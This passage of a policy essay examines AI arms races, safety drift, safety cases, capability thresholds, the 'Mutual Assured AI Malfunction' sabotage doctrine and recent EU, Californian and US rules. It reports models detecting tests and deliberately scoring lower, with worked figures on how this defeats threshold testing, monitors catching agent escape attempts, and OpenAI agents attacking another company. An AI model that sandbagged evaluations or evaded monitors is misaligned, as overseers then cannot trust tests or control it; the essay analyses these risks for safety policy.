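Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. According to Rendall and colleagues, he wanted the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would give it time to work on safety later. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives this some support, since a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions. But the leader in the model always wants to be as safe as possible. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead to improve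 safety, or that China would wait quietly while the lead grew. A leader whose staff were used to short tests might also see no reason to lengthen them.

The Center has four other proposals: reports on where training data come from, AI that defends against cyberattacks, human oversight and public control. Public control, for instance through one international project, would remove the rivals but not the deadlines and habits that cause drift. Hendrycks and colleagues want people to check important AI decisions and, above all, to make any decision to launch nuclear weapons themselves. This oversight might prevent a race from ending in disaster without slowing it.

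Human oversight can also weaken over time, and a law that requires someone to approve each decision can't easily make that person think about it. Dobbe cites research warning that overseers may approve an AI system's recommendations without scrutiny, then take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. An officer who has seen a machine give a thousand correct warnings will probably check the next one less carefully.

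### What would stop drift?

Rasmussen expects that if a safety margin is widened to counter drift, people will use up the extra room. Suppose an AI team runs 10 risky experiments a month, each with a 1% chance of causing an accident. A new monitor prevents 90% of accidents, so the team feels safe enough to run 100 experiments a month. It still has an accident about once every ten months. But in a month when the monitor breaks down, the team can expect one accident, ten times its usual rate. Rasmussen warns that such an improvement can leave a system less safe overall if it makes the loss of control more abrupt or recovery harder.

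Rasmussen's warning that safety campaigns work only while they last also applies to the safety culture that the Center wants AI companies to build. A company couldn't build it once, after an accident, and expect it to persist through years of launches without incident.

Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to have people practice near a visible boundary. Pilots do something like this when they learn to recover from a stall in a simulator. An AI company's staff could rehearse stopping an agent that has escaped from its testing environment, but they wouldn't learn from this which experiments could let an agent escape, and they need to know that too.

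Rasmussen explains that nuclear engineers rely on predictive models because they can't find the boundary by studying past meltdowns. They estimate how often each safeguard would fail and calculate the overall risk. Once the authorities accept that risk, the assumptions behind the calculation become conditions for running the plant. If engineers assumed that a pump fails once in 1,000 starts, the staff must check that it fails no more often than that. They can then detect drift when an assumption no longer holds, long before an accident.

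A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could do this for AI. Suppose a developer's case assumes that its monitors catch 95% of escape attempts. If a later test shows they catch only 80%, four times as many attempts would get through as the case assumed. The case has then failed even if no agent has escaped, and the developer has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on anyone feeling alarmed. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal treats a full safety case only as a goal.

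A safety case for AI may leave out a danger that nobody has thought of, a weakness that safety cases for nuclear plants mostly lack. For similar reasons, Dobbe, following Leveson, is wary of relying on estimated probabilities. He recommends assuming that the AI model will sometimes fail and checking that other safeguards work when it does. A safety case can follow this advice if it rests on tested safeguards rather than on a claim that the model is well behaved.

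Most leading developers already use a simpler method, the *capability threshold*. A company decides in advance that a model with certain abilities needs stronger safeguards, then tests for those abilities. This gives staff a visible limit, but only if the tests are accurate. Rendall and colleagues say current capability assessments are imprecise and often off target. They also cite a 2025 study and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour.

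Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70, and its true ability is 72. If the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the model has a 34% chance of scoring below 70 and seeming safe. Averaging four independent tests lowers that chance to 21%. But if the model recognises the tests and scores 5 points lower than it could, the chance is 73% with one test and 88% with four. Averaging more tests reduces random error but not this 5-point bias, so it makes the company more confident that a dangerous model is safe.

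A threshold also describes the model rather than the company. The same model is more dangerous at a company with weak security or tired staff, so a score can't show how close that company is to an accident. Companies can also move their own thresholds, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Thresholds are still better than nothing. One led OpenAI to pause training in August 2026, although its agents had already attacked another company by then.

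### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose a much less cooperative remedy for races between states. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world with AI threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of its system. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, by secretly disrupting its training or even attacking its data centres. If every state expects this, they argue, no state will dare to seek such dominance.

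They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals partly see what happens inside them. The rest of their strategy is for states to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to strengthen themselves by making chips at home and adopting AI in their economies and armed forces.

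Like the *Overview*, the later text blames competition between states rather than unusually reckless leaders, but its tone is very different. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues called cooperation "paramount" and warned that better weapons don't guarantee security, because rivals improve theirs too. Two years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that voluntary pauses by industry couldn't stop the race and that adopting AI-enabled weapons was increasingly essential.

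The two positions are partly compatible. The *Overview* called for agreements with enforcement, and a threat of sabotage is a crude form of enforcement for states with no court to appeal to. Rivals can also cooperate against terrorists while threatening each other's data centres. But sabotage and spying could destroy the trust that a wider agreement would need. Wang can't have helped build that trust when, as Transformer reports, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

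The threat of sabotage deters a state only if its leaders believe sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose they value AI dominance at 1 and the present balance of power at 0.5. If rivals sabotage the state's project, it returns to the present balance but loses an expensive data centre, for a total of 0.4. Trying for dominance is then the better choice unless the leaders put the chance of successful sabotage above 83%. If retaliation also did enough damage to lower the total to 0, a chance above 50% would be enough to deter them.

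The main criticism is that sabotage might fail or start a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. Bombing data centres might be enough, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. They add that a government might take that risk if it saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage. The threat may therefore become believable only in a dangerous crisis, rather than early on, when carrying it out would be safest.

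*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, and that progress in chips and algorithms will probably make it temporary. States would also want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, which might encourage the systems to seek power. The paper concedes that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, so these objections don't show that MAIM would be worse than no restraint.

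MAIM would do little about drift. The *Overview* quoted Danzig's remark that deterrence reduces attacks, not accidents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that rivals may sabotage a careless project as well as an ambitious one, but spies can spot a new data centre more easily than safety tests that get 5% shorter each year. Deterrence may also encourage complacency. Rendall and colleagues think that decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if nuclear deterrence will always work.

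### What do current rules do?

The European Union, California and the US federal government all introduced rules for powerful AI models in 2025 or 2026.

| Rule | Main targets | Main duties | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | Models on the EU market, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations | Test models, reduce severe risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
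| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | The public and state officials |
| US pre-release access framework | Developers that take part | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | The federal government |

The EU's duties do the most to reduce rivalry between companies. They cover all companies that sell a powerful model in Europe, wherever they are based, so a careful developer has less reason to fear a careless competitor. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those fines might still be too small to deter a company that expects an early launch to win it a whole market.

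The EU's rules could also reveal drift. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties. Companies that follow it define acceptable levels of risk and leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments. Rasmussen would expect them to use up that margin. The AI Office is more likely to catch this if it compares each model's report with the company's first report rather than only with the previous one.

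SB 53 does less about rivalry because it sets no minimum testing standard. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its promises. A company that promises more than its rivals therefore takes on more legal risk, which is a reason to promise little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest of these developers.

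California's law is better at revealing drift. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The last duty matters because a model can do harm before any customer has used it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

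Rasmussen described a similar approach in American workplace law, which requires employers to remove recognised hazards but lets them decide how. He thought it suited industries that change too fast for detailed rules, as AI does. But he warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". Under SB 53, officials learn when a company rewrites its framework, but they may not find out if its staff start applying the existing one less strictly, unless an employee reports it.

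The American federal framework is harder to judge. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that calls for voluntary access and rules out mandatory licensing. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

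A waiting period that applied equally to every developer would reduce rivalry, because nobody could gain by skipping it. Government tests during that period could also find dangers a company had missed. Suppose a company tests a model for two weeks, and each week of testing has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous ability. Four more weeks of government tests, if they were equally good, would raise the chance of finding it from 36% to 74%. If the company then stopped its own tests because the government was checking anyway, the chance would fall to 59%. Users would still be safer than before, but they would lose much of the added protection.

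Officials would need to treat companies alike, and outsiders can't tell whether they do. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer that doesn't know what its rivals must do may still rush, or lobby for better treatment. The government could notice a gradual decline in safety by comparing successive models, but without a published standard, nobody else can tell whether the government's standards are slipping.

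These rules do little about a race between militaries. The EU AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 regulates private developers, and the federal framework leaves the checks to a government that is itself competing with China.
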